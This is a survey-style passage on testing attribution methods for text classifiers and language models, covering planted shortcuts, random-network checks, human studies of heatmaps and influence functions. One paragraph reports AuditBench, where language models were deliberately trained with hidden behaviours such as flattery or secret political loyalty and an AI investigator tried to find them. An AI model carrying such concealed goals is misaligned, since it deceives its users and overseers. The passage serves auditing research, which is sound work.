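In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the default through to the output. One feature promotes singular verbs unless a plural noun suppresses it, and this suppression matters more than any direct support for plural verbs. The model also copies a plural signal from the subject onto all the words that follow. This causes errors after "The lawyers that the minister", where the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister". Removing the signal from "minister" removed much of the error. The reverse case, "The lawyer that the ministers", caused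 fewer errors, which fits the idea that stray plural evidence interferes more than stray singular evidence.

Linguists have long described the singular as the unmarked, or default, number. Solinsky and Pakhomov also cite studies in which plural nouns produce more brain activity than singular ones. They suggest that the asymmetry comes from human language rather than from the way a particular system learns.

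However, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, found a preference for the plural in transformers. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested them every 100 steps. Early in training, accuracy rose sharply on plural verbs and fell on singular verbs. The models overcame this preference in simple sentences, but it lasted throughout training in questions and in sentences with nested clauses. The early pattern is what one would expect from models that have learned how common each verb form is but not yet how agreement works.

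Other transformer studies show that the subject matters when a model chooses a verb's number, but not how the model chooses without it. Arras and colleagues applied decomposition methods to about 29,000 natural sentences. In the correct predictions of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, AttnLRP ranked the subject among the two highest-scoring tokens 88.5% of the time, compared with 24% for random scores. But they assumed the subject was the correct token for the methods to identify, and their main results did not separate singular from plural verbs, so they would not reveal a default to either number. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer that chose the right number in over 99% of template sentences. Blocking one attention link from the verb to the subject cut accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs.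 If half the subjects were singular, the model could have scored 50% either by always choosing the singular or by guessing at random.

A single model may also have both the singular and plural preferences. In the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied, the constants inside the network favoured singular verbs, while those in the output layer favoured plural ones. A transformer could mark only plural nouns and still prefer plural verbs when it can't find the subject of a hard sentence. To test this, a researcher would have to measure both preferences in one model, by splitting its errors by number and then removing the plural features from the same sentences.

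## Testing the method on a model whose shortcut is known

Hao's high scores for "the" may reflect either the LSTM or the method. Similarly, if a heatmap does not highlight "7/10", the model may ignore ratings or the method may have missed them. One way to test the method is to build a model that certainly relies on a particular cue and check whether the method highlights it. If it doesn't, then its failure to highlight a cue in a real model is only weak evidence that the model ignores that cue.

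Earlier evaluations of explanation methods mostly used substitutes for knowing which words a model relied on. Bastings and colleagues list several, including human judgements of which words matter, the change in a model's output when words are removed, and simpler models trained to imitate the original. These substitutes led to conflicting recommendations, so the researchers designed a test in which the experimenter knows which shortcut the model uses.

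### Planting a shortcut

The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that decides the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut and set each label to whatever the shortcut dictates. Add enough of these to make the dataset 20% larger. Build a separate test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
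4. Run both on the shortcut-only test set. The first should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Rank the tokens of each test example with every attribution method under study.
6. Count how often the shortcut tokens come out on top.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label, "#0" for label 0 and "#1" for label 1. In the "token in context" type, these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" type, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the first one determines the label. The last two types are closer to a real rating such as "7/10", whose meaning depends on both numbers and their order.

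The special tokens do not occur in the original data, so no example contradicts the rule. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into some of the original examples without changing the labels. This stops the model from treating any special token as a sign that a text is artificial.

They used three datasets: film-review sentences of about 20 tokens (SST2), IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They combined each dataset with each of three shortcuts and tested all nine combinations on an LSTM and on BERT. The models trained on the enlarged data got at least 99.7% right on the shortcut-only tests, and those trained on the original data got 50%. The first group must have been applying the shortcut, because the second group's chance-level score shows that nothing else in the text gave the label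 away. Planting a shortcut lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts, so a developer who looked only at those tests would hardly have noticed it.

The main measure is precision. If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, it is the share of them among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}$$

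The other measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to read to find all the shortcut tokens. Two methods with a precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut may have very different mean ranks, since one may rank the second shortcut token third and the other may rank it much lower.

### What the methods found

The table gives the precision of each method. The three numbers in each cell are for SST2, IMDB and the toxicity data. The integrated gradients results are for explanations of logits and use 100 steps. The LIME results use 3,000 altered versions of each text, made by replacing words with the unknown-word token.

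| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient mean | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
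| BERT, integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.27 / 0.18 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.95 |
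| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

The gradient norm, the simplest method, works best for BERT by a wide margin. For the LSTM, it usually finds only one token of a two-token shortcut. On ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, a developer would have to read 50 tokens on average to find both, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its output to its input, but they did not test this.

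An easy test can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Gradient times input is perfect on every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision falls to 0.35 when the shortcut needs a context token in an IMDB review. Anyone who had planted only single-token shortcuts would have trusted the method to find ratings such as "7/10".

Small choices in the software matter as much as the choice of method. A token's gradient has one entry for each entry of its embedding, and the software must combine these into one score, for example by taking their norm or their mean. Suppose the gradient has two entries, (3, −3) for the shortcut token and (0.1, 0.1) for a filler word. The shortcut token ranks higher by the norm (4.24 against 0.14), but the filler word ranks higher by the mean (0.1 against 0). On BERT, replacing the norm with the mean lowers precision from 0.87–1.00 to 0.34–0.46.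 Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean in a 2021 study because a norm has no sign, and they found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute that result to the mean.

The low scores of gradient times input on BERT may also be partly a matter of sign. For single tokens in SST2, its precision is 0.29 and its mean rank is 17. If the token comes first in 29% of the texts, its average place in the rest must be

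$$\frac{17 - 0.29 \times 1}{0.71} \approx 23.5$$

which is about the last place in a text of this length. The method seems to have given the shortcut either the highest score or the most negative one. The ranking counts a strongly negative score as a miss, but a developer who looked at the heatmap might well notice a word in the deepest shade of the opposite colour.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input, in all nine combinations. A likely reason is BERT's first normalisation layer. The path from zero multiplies every embedding by a factor $\alpha$, and if the next step normalises each vector, that factor has no effect on the output:

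$$f(\alpha x) = f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla f(x)$$

Every point on the path then gives the same ranking, so averaging over 1,000 points is no better than using one. The formula by Ali and colleagues showed that normalisation would also make each token's gradient times input almost zero, so rounding errors could decide the sign. The mask baseline avoids this because the path to it changes the direction of the vectors as well as their length. It did better than the zero baseline on seven of the nine combinations and equally well on the other two, but it matched the gradient norm only once, on single tokens in IMDB reviews. The padding baseline did worse than the zero baseline on six of the nine.

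These numbers come from a single training run per model, so small differences may not hold up. They also may not carry over to real cues, because the planted tokens are new to the model's vocabulary, while a word such as "excellent" has a meaning of its own. But the results do not depend on the rest of the text being uninformative. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they inserted shortcuts that contradicted the original label.

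### Making the model need the cue

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) criticises the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues on this point. The background of each photograph in that study indicated whether the animal was a dog or a bird, so Adebayo and colleagues expected a correct heatmap to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify the pictures from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a heatmap that highlighted the dog might have been correct.

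Their remedy is to damage the labels first. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. Whatever the original text or image contains, a two-class model that relies on it can then expect an accuracy of no more than

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

They then plant a cue that matches the new labels. A model that clearly exceeds $p^*$ on a large test set must be using the cue. With $r = 0.5$, the original content is useless for predicting the label. Bastings and colleagues do much the same in their extra 20% of examples, where the label is unrelated to the original text, but leave the rest of the data unchanged. Their models therefore still learn sentiment, as a real classifier would, while a model trained entirely on random labels learns only the cue.

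In one test, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews and changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer got over 97% right, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review indicated the label. When these were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. The standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, so a developer who trained the model once could have seen a clear pattern or none.

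They also tested models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. The selected words were almost all articles, but they included some from the uninformative half and left out some from the informative half. Even though the classifier receives only the selected words, the selection does not show which of them made a difference.

Shortcuts that depend on a missing cue are a separate problem. In the image experiments by Zhou and colleagues, only the positive class carried an artificial mark, such as a watermark. The model could predict "negative" from the absence of a mark, and the heatmaps were often worse at showing this than at showing a mark that was present. In text, a missing word has no position to highlight. If a classifier predicts "negative" unless it finds a high rating, highlighting would not reveal the shortcut in reviews without one. The LSTM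 that used "he" when it had no evidence of a woman is a similar case. The tests by Bastings and colleagues do not cover missing cues, because each label had its own token or token order.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers "dry run" their explanation method on models that are guaranteed to use known features before they analyse the real one. The advice comes from the image experiments but also suits text. For the film classifier, a developer could take reviews of the usual length, plant an ordered pair that resembles a rating, and use the real model's architecture and software settings. The results for BERT and the LSTM show why all of these need to match the real case.

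### Natural sentences with a known subject

Planted tokens are artificial, and a method that finds "#0" may not also find a plural noun. The benchmark that Arras and colleagues built uses real sentences from Wikipedia instead, and grammar determines which tokens a method should find. Each sentence has one to four nouns between the subject and the verb, all opposite in number to the subject. A parser identifies the verb's subject. Each method then explains the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, and it scores a point if a token of the subject is among the two tokens it ranks highest. The benchmark counts only sentences in which the model prefers the correct verb form.

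| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP performs best on Llama and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, and the same is true for larger versions of both models. AttnLRP ties with the gradient norm on BERT-base but is clearly ahead on BERT-large, with 64.1% against 55.5%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between models built from similar parts.

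The gradient norm does well on BERT-base, as it did with the planted shortcuts, but is barely better than random on Llama. Its success on BERT is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a current language model. Gradient times input does poorly on all three.

Gradient times input scored 26.2% on GPT-2, which is slightly below chance but would look like a weak signal without the random scores for comparison. Chance is higher for GPT-2 and Llama because they read only the words before the verb, typically eight or nine tokens, while BERT reads the whole sentence. The random scores also revealed a flaw in another measure. Arras and colleagues tried counting a token as correct if it was in the subject and scored above zero, or was outside the subject and scored zero or less. Random scores got 50% on this measure, and most of the methods did worse. A gradient norm is almost always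 positive, so it can be correct only on tokens in the subject, and it got 4% on BERT. The measure was too strict because it assumed that a good method gives no positive score to words outside the subject.

The labels need checking as well. Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar benchmark and scored each method by how high it ranked the subject, averaging one divided by the subject's rank, so that first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues later found that the benchmark's labels gave the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. In "The officers that the parents hate laugh", this would make "officers" the expected answer for "hate". With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on the same model.

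### Must a correct answer rest on the subject?

The benchmark's answer key assumes that evidence for the correct verb is concentrated on the subject, which is a more serious weakness than the parser. The assumption holds for English grammar, but a model can get the right verb in another way.

The choice of sentences rules out one such route. Lu and colleagues found that a second plural noun helped their LSTM choose a plural verb, but in this benchmark the nouns between the subject and the verb always have the wrong number, so copying from them leads to a wrong answer. The model can still get the number from other words. In "The farmers smile and swim", it can take the number of "swim" from "smile", and a word like "these" or "many" also indicates the number. BERT can use words after the verb too, such as "themselves". A method that correctly reported the model's use of any of these words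 would lose a point.

A model could also answer correctly by default. Plural verbs are correct in 67% of the sentences, so a model that always chose the plural would get two thirds right without reading the subject. The models are 92% to 97% accurate, so a default cannot explain all their answers, but it could explain many of them. If a model prefers the singular unless it finds a plural, as the LSTM in the previous section did, a faithful method may give a singular subject a low score.

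The premise therefore holds for most sentences but not all, and the benchmark does not show where it fails. In the 11.6% of Llama sentences where AttnLRP misses the subject, the method may be wrong, or the model may have used another word. The same doubt applies to the comparison between model families, since GPT-2 may rely on other words more often than Llama does. One could reduce this uncertainty by keeping only the sentences where changing the subject's number, and nothing else, reverses the model's preference. Arras and colleagues suggest adding synthetic tasks, which give better control over such biases.

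Even a correct result on grammar may not hold for other tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods that score attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of words. On four subject-verb tasks, gradient times input scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14 on each, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20.

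### Comparison with a random network

An easier check needs no planted cue. Sarpong and Commey describe two versions, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image models in 2018. In the first, the developer replaces the model's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and recomputes the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain what the model learned. In the second, the developer trains a new model on shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with the originals. Two older image methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, are known to fail the first version.

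Decomposition methods can also fail the randomization test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of them, SplitLRP, ranked the parts of an image almost identically after the network's last three layers were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original heatmaps. A measure that compares the heatmaps' visual structure gave an agreement of only about 0.5, so the result depends partly on the measure used. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out that structural measure because Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that such scores can stay misleadingly high, since some of the input's structure survives when only the upper layers are random.

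Passing the check proves little, because a method whose scores were pure noise would also pass. Its scores would change completely with every new set of weights. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, and a planted shortcut is the stronger test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) made comparison with a random network a general standard. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper ran a similar test by giving 300 IMDB sentences to a BERT model whose weights were all random. Some summary measures of the model's internal vectors correlated with the sentiment labels at the usual 5% threshold,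 again without correction. A probe, a small classifier trained on the internal vectors, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

Neither of these is an attribution method. A probe can succeed because random weights still pass on information about which words are in the text, but that is not evidence about heatmaps. The paper relies on the 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues for attribution.

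What does carry over is the comparison. A random BERT will also produce a heatmap for every review, so the existence of highlights is no evidence of anything. Suppose that ratings get the top score in 60% of the reviews that contain one. To judge this figure, a developer can compute the same figure $T_b$ for $B$ copies of the model with random weights and compare them with the original figure $T$:

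$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random copies are enough to get below the 5% threshold, since 1/21 is 0.048. If the method also ranks ratings highest about 60% of the time on these copies, it may just favour digits or rare tokens. The warning about many comparisons also applies, since a developer who tests 10,000 words for unusual scores at the 5% level should expect about 500 to pass by chance.

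The protocol by Bastings and colleagues already includes a more demanding comparison than a random network, the model trained on the original data. This model has learned the task but not the shortcut. If a method highlights "#0" as strongly in this model as in the one trained with the shortcut, the method is reacting to an odd token rather than a learned rule.

### Planted tests on large language models

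BERT and the LSTM are small by today's standards. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers built on Gemma-3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters that also reads images. In one dataset, each input consisted of a handwritten digit and a short text record. In 2% of the inputs, a line beginning "Site:" revealed the label. Before testing any explanation, they checked how often the classifier followed this line when the other evidence contradicted it. It did so in 77% of cases, and they kept only those.

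They then measured the overlap between the text each method highlighted and the planted line, where 1 means a perfect match. Gradient times input scored 0.24, and KernelSHAP, the version of LIME that estimates Shapley values, scored 0.62. Two methods that search for decisive evidence, including the authors' own, scored 1.00. But the authors' method edits whole lines, which makes it easier to match a planted line exactly, and the test drew on a pool of only 15 inputs per group. The weak result for gradient times input fits the earlier findings on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama.

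For models that write their answers, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts in which only one of the examples contains the information needed for the answer, so the experimenter knows which example a good explanation should pick out. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the methods differed widely in how much credit they gave the reasoning, and one gave it over 80% of the total score. The right example may still have determined the answer through the reasoning, but a heatmap of the last step would then hide its influence.

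Some newer benchmarks have gone back to using a proxy for the words a model relied on. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) scores methods on 2,000 paragraphs in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed to answer a question. Their agreement shows which words those two models find relevant, so if the model under test took a shortcut, a method that revealed it would score lower.

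Instance attribution, which looks for influential training examples, can also be tested with planted facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* trains language models on invented facts, so the models can only have learned them from known documents. Repeating a fact across documents made the sources harder to find, as did adding documents with similar wording. The evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document diluted it. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens and using the log-odds gradients described earlier increased the share of correct documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points.

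Planting also works for written explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited the knowledge stored in language models to create pairs of explanations, one true of the model and one not. With these pairs, they tested the measures researchers use to rate such explanations, and every measure often failed to beat a random baseline.

The way a behaviour is planted can determine which tools find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI investigator look for them. In one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, tools that read or alter the model's internal vectors raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools made almost no difference for models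 that had learned from example conversations. These tools do not score input words, but the lesson also applies to planted shortcuts, because a model trained hard on one artificial rule may store it in an unusually visible way.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested that worry on behaviours nobody had planted. They collected surprising answers that language models gave to ordinary prompts, edited the prompts and recorded whether the behaviour changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Another AI model then tried to predict the effect of such edits, with or without help from three tools that read a model's internal vectors. All three tools had helped to uncover planted behaviours in earlier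 studies, but none improved the predictions here. A word-attribution method that finds every planted token could also fail on a real shortcut, which may be weaker, more spread out and mixed with proper evidence.

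## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

A planted shortcut tests whether a method can find a cue that the developer already knows about. With a real model, the developer doesn't know which cue to look for, or whether there is one. They have to notice something odd in many heatmaps where most of the highlighted words look reasonable. Even a method that passes every planted test can fail here, because the person reading its output may overlook the cue.

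### What a reader of heatmaps misses

A developer who suspects that a film classifier relies on actors' names will notice every highlighted name and may skip the reviews where names had no effect. Zhou and colleagues, who showed how poorly the "memorable" example generalises, also tested whether reading more explanations helps. They simulated an analyst who reads explanations for 1, 10 or 30 sentences and then states rules about strongly positive words and filler words. Rules based on a belief, such as "more positive words get higher scores", often failed on new sentences. After ten sentences, only one rule held for more than 80% of the words it covered. Recording a separate range of scores for every word in 30 sentences produced more than 500 rules, and similar words often had very different ranges.

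Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules more carefully, using software that showed which words broke each rule. The rules held for about 90% of the words, but their ranges were so wide that a random score would have fallen inside them about 75% of the time. Unexpectedly, the work also showed that filler words tended to get slightly positive scores, because masking them made the sentence ungrammatical and the model rated ungrammatical sentences as more negative. This pattern would be hard to see in one heatmap, since each filler word's score is small.

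Some cues are hard to see in a heatmap because they aren't words. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen heatmaps. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, make a similar point about the word-overlap rule. In the test sentences by McCoy and colleagues, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a heatmap that reflected the rule perfectly might highlight everything. If a classifier relies on a review's length, every word adds a little and none stands out. If it relies on the last sentence, the heatmaps will highlight different words in each review, and the developer will see the pattern only by comparing where the highlights fall.

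### Known and unknown cues in images

The main experiments on whether explanations reveal an unknown cue used images, so their numbers don't carry over directly to text. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the background indicated which animal was in the image, and the network classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them (a sky for birds, a bamboo forest for dogs) as the matching animal. Heatmaps from all the methods tested put weight on the background.

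They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with two of the heatmap methods and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median fell to 2 with the first two methods but stayed at 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants said that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong, which would not be the case for a shortcut that leaves the predictions correct.

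The participants did not know in advance which cue to look for, but the study did not test what difference knowing would make. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. To check that a model used the cue, they added it to images from other classes. A model counted as relying on the cue if this changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class with the planted cue, and as normal if it changed fewer than 10%.

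When the image contained the tag and the model used it, the heatmaps usually showed this. But they often seemed to show the model using the tag when it didn't. The table gives the visual similarity between each heatmap and an ideal one that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Images | Method | Model uses the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
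| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

A developer could hardly tell the two models apart by this measure for the dogs. A sharp-edged tag may get a high score whether or not it affects the prediction, and digits in a text might too. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

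To simulate a search for an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' heatmaps for ordinary images without the tag. If these look alike, a developer who has no tagged image will see nothing wrong. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the methods give no warning in this situation. However, they describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the two models, although the difference didn't point to a tag.

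The 2022 study also included a larger experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. It randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious cues. The table shows the participants' median willingness to recommend a dog classifier.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
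|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, so the typical participant became less sure of it but did not reject it. Only people who knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores gave it a median rating below 3. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", affects the prediction of a class, so it works best when the user already knows which shortcut to test for.

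Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how the earlier 2022 study measured similarity. They made artificial heatmaps for a model with a planted stripe. The ideal heatmap scored 1.000 on the measure for known cues, and pure noise scored 0.965. Because the gap is so small, a score is hard to interpret without knowing what noise would score.

Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict, from an explanation, whether the model being explained uses a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 image models with it and 100 without. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on pictures of flat shapes and 99% to 100% on pictures of solid ones. On the solid shapes, accuracy was at least 98% even for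 images that did not contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing unusual.

So the heatmaps contained information about the shortcut that human readers missed. This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the cue it was meant to detect, while a developer has one model and no labels. Still, the result suggests that a program might find patterns that people miss, if it can do so without knowing the cue.

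### Pooling scores across a dataset

For text, a program can average each word's scores over thousands of reviews and list the words that score highest. "Spielberg" might look harmless in one heatmap but suspicious near the top of such a list. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a search based on this idea, with two further steps to separate shortcuts from words that belong to the task.

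They first average each word's attention weight in a BERT classifier, multiplied by the probability of the predicted label and with a minus sign for negative predictions. Rare words can get high averages by accident, so the method subtracts a penalty from the logarithm of the normalised average $I_w$:

$$\hat{I}_w = \log I_w - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_w)}$$

Here $c_w$ is the number of times the word occurs. With $\lambda = 6$, a word that occurs once loses 8.7, while a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.9.

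The second step runs the same model on another dataset for the same task and looks for words that rank high in only one dataset. "Spielberg" should matter only for film reviews, for example, while "great" should matter for restaurant reviews too. This step can also pick out legitimate words such as "delicious", which matters mostly for restaurants but is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive. The third step therefore replaces each remaining word with near-synonyms and measures how much accuracy changes. Wang and colleagues reason that a model that understands a word should treat its synonyms similarly. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive.

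Three crowd workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table gives the share of the top 50 words they judged to be shortcuts after each step.

| Reviews | High average score | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

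The shortcuts in the kitchen reviews included brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex. Attention weights are a weak measure of importance, but replacing them with integrated gradients barely changed the results, which were then 34% for films and 60% for Yelp.

The crowd workers could judge whether "Cuisinart" expresses a sentiment, but not whether the model relied on it. Only the synonym swaps provide evidence about the model, and they are imperfect. One swap changed "iPhone" to "ipod", a different product. The percentages therefore show what share of the listed words have no obvious connection with sentiment, and a developer would still have to test whether the model relies on each one.

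The expected shortcut was clearer in another test, where the model had to tell surgeons from physicians using their biographies. The data contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, which encouraged the model to use gender. Six of the ten top-ranked words were gendered, such as "she" and "his", and the top 50 included 9 of the 12 gendered words listed in an earlier study.

A serious weakness of comparing datasets is that it misses shortcuts the datasets share. If reviewers on two sites both write "7/10", the rating will rank high in both datasets and the method will classify it as a proper part of the task. The same could happen with "never" in SNLI and MultiNLI, since crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both. The second dataset needs to come from people who write differently, not just about a different subject. Single words are also the wrong unit for a rating, although Wang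 and colleagues note that one could pool scores for longer phrases.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Pooling still produces a list of words. To find a cue such as word overlap, a developer can use instance attribution, which identifies the training examples that led the model to its answer, and look for what those examples have in common. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed doing this with influence functions, a technique from robust statistics.

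The direct way to measure a training example's influence would be to delete it, train the model again and see how the prediction changes. That is too slow to repeat for thousands of examples, so an influence function estimates the result from the trained model. Let $L$ be the loss, which is small when the model is confident in the answer, and let $\theta$ be the model's weights. The influence of training example $z$ on the prediction for $x$ is

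$$I(z, x) = \nabla_\theta L(x)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The last factor is the direction in which training on $z$ moves the weights. The matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the average training loss. Training on $z$ moves the weights less in directions where the curvature is high, because moving them there raises the loss on the other examples more. The first factor converts this movement into a change in the loss on $x$.

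Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is −3 for the training example and −2 for the test example, and the curvature is 4. Giving the training example a little extra importance $\epsilon$ moves the weight by $3\epsilon/4$, which lowers the test loss by $2 \times 0.75\epsilon = 1.5\epsilon$, so the influence is 1.5. In a training set of 10,000 examples, deleting this one would raise the test loss by about 1.5/10,000. A positive score means that the example supports the prediction. One example rarely matters much, so the developer has to look for what many influential examples share.

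In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied influence functions to BERT. The mathematics guarantees a good estimate of influence only for simpler models, so they checked the estimates by removing training examples and retraining. Removing the 10% with the most positive influence lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 6.0% for sentiment analysis and 11.6% for natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment analysis and left it almost unchanged for natural language inference.

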